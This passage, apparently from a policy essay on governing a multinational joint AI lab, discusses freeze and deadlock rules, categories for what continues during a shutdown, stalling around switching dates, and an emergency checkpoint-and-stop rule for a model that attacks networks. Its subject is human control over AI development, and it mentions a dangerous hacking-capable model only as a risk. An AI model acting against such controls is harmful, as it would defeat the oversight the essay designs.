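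The staged design works least well for a finished model. A trial could produce evidence that laboratory tests can't, which might persuade C, D or E. But it would also let A and B deploy a model on a small scale with fewer votes than the treaty requires. Even a few hundred users could do serious harm with a model that was very good at hacking. Members who worry mainly about the worst outcome would do better with a plain freeze here, particularly since a finished model doesn't tie up the training chips.

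The staged design helps most with the flaw. Freezing the model would disrupt every user because of one feature, and waiting for the next test would leave the feature available to criminals for weeks. The panel is essential because without it, only the members could extend the officer's order, and their deadlock would restore the flawed feature on day 15. Anthropic's framework deals with a similar problem by letting a court decide whether an agency's emergency restrictions remain in force.

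### Arguments over categories, stalling and emergencies

Mixed defaults give members a new dispute, over which category a decision belongs to, because the category determines the default outcome. The American rules on funding gaps show how much can depend on interpretation. Funding gaps apparently had more limited effects before the late 1970s. Agencies still follow an analysis that the Attorney General first set out in 1980, but they apply it case by case, and critics disputed some of their decisions in the 2025 shutdown.

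Planning reduces this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns and Executive Branch Operations* (2026) explains that agency heads decide which activities may continue, in consultation with their lawyers, and must keep shutdown plans ready. A joint lab's managers could list each run's activities and assign each one to a category before the members approved the run. Anything missing from the list would fall under the stricter default. Members would still disagree about the list, but before they knew which side a label would help. Lawfare notes that American shutdowns offer limited transparency about what continues, so members should also be able to see which of the lab's activities continue during a deadlock.

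A known switching date creates a different problem, because whoever benefits from the next stage can wait for it. Finke warns that developers who expected a cap to lapse could spend the time preparing a larger effort, and that lobbyists would naturally target the date. In the two-bloc example, waiting gives Go no more than the treaty already allows. But A and B could undermine the 60-day freeze by delaying the tests, so that training resumed before C, D and E had learned anything.

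The lab could prevent this by resuming the run after 60 days or when independent testers had finished an agreed set of tests, whichever came later. It would also need an outer limit, perhaps 120 days, because otherwise C, D and E could keep the run frozen by dragging out the tests. Making the next stage short would also help, since nobody gains much by waiting out a freeze to get ten more days of training.

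The most practical worry is that complicated rules will fail in an emergency. If a model starts attacking computer networks at night, the engineers on duty shouldn't have to work out which of six categories applies. They need one simple instruction: if in doubt, save a checkpoint and stop. Stopping a training run by mistake for a few hours would do little harm compared with what a dangerous model could do. The lab could also keep an older, approved version of a deployed model ready, so that stopping the new one wouldn't leave hospitals without a model to use.

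Communication can also fail. Petrie suggests making chip licences valid for several days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut anything down, and planning other ways to deliver the licences. Votes need a similar precaution. If the threshold were two-thirds of the votes cast, losing contact with E would have the same effect as E's withdrawal, and the run would continue. The five-member lab avoids this by requiring two-thirds of all votes, but a member's silence then counts as a vote against, which makes a deadlock more likely.
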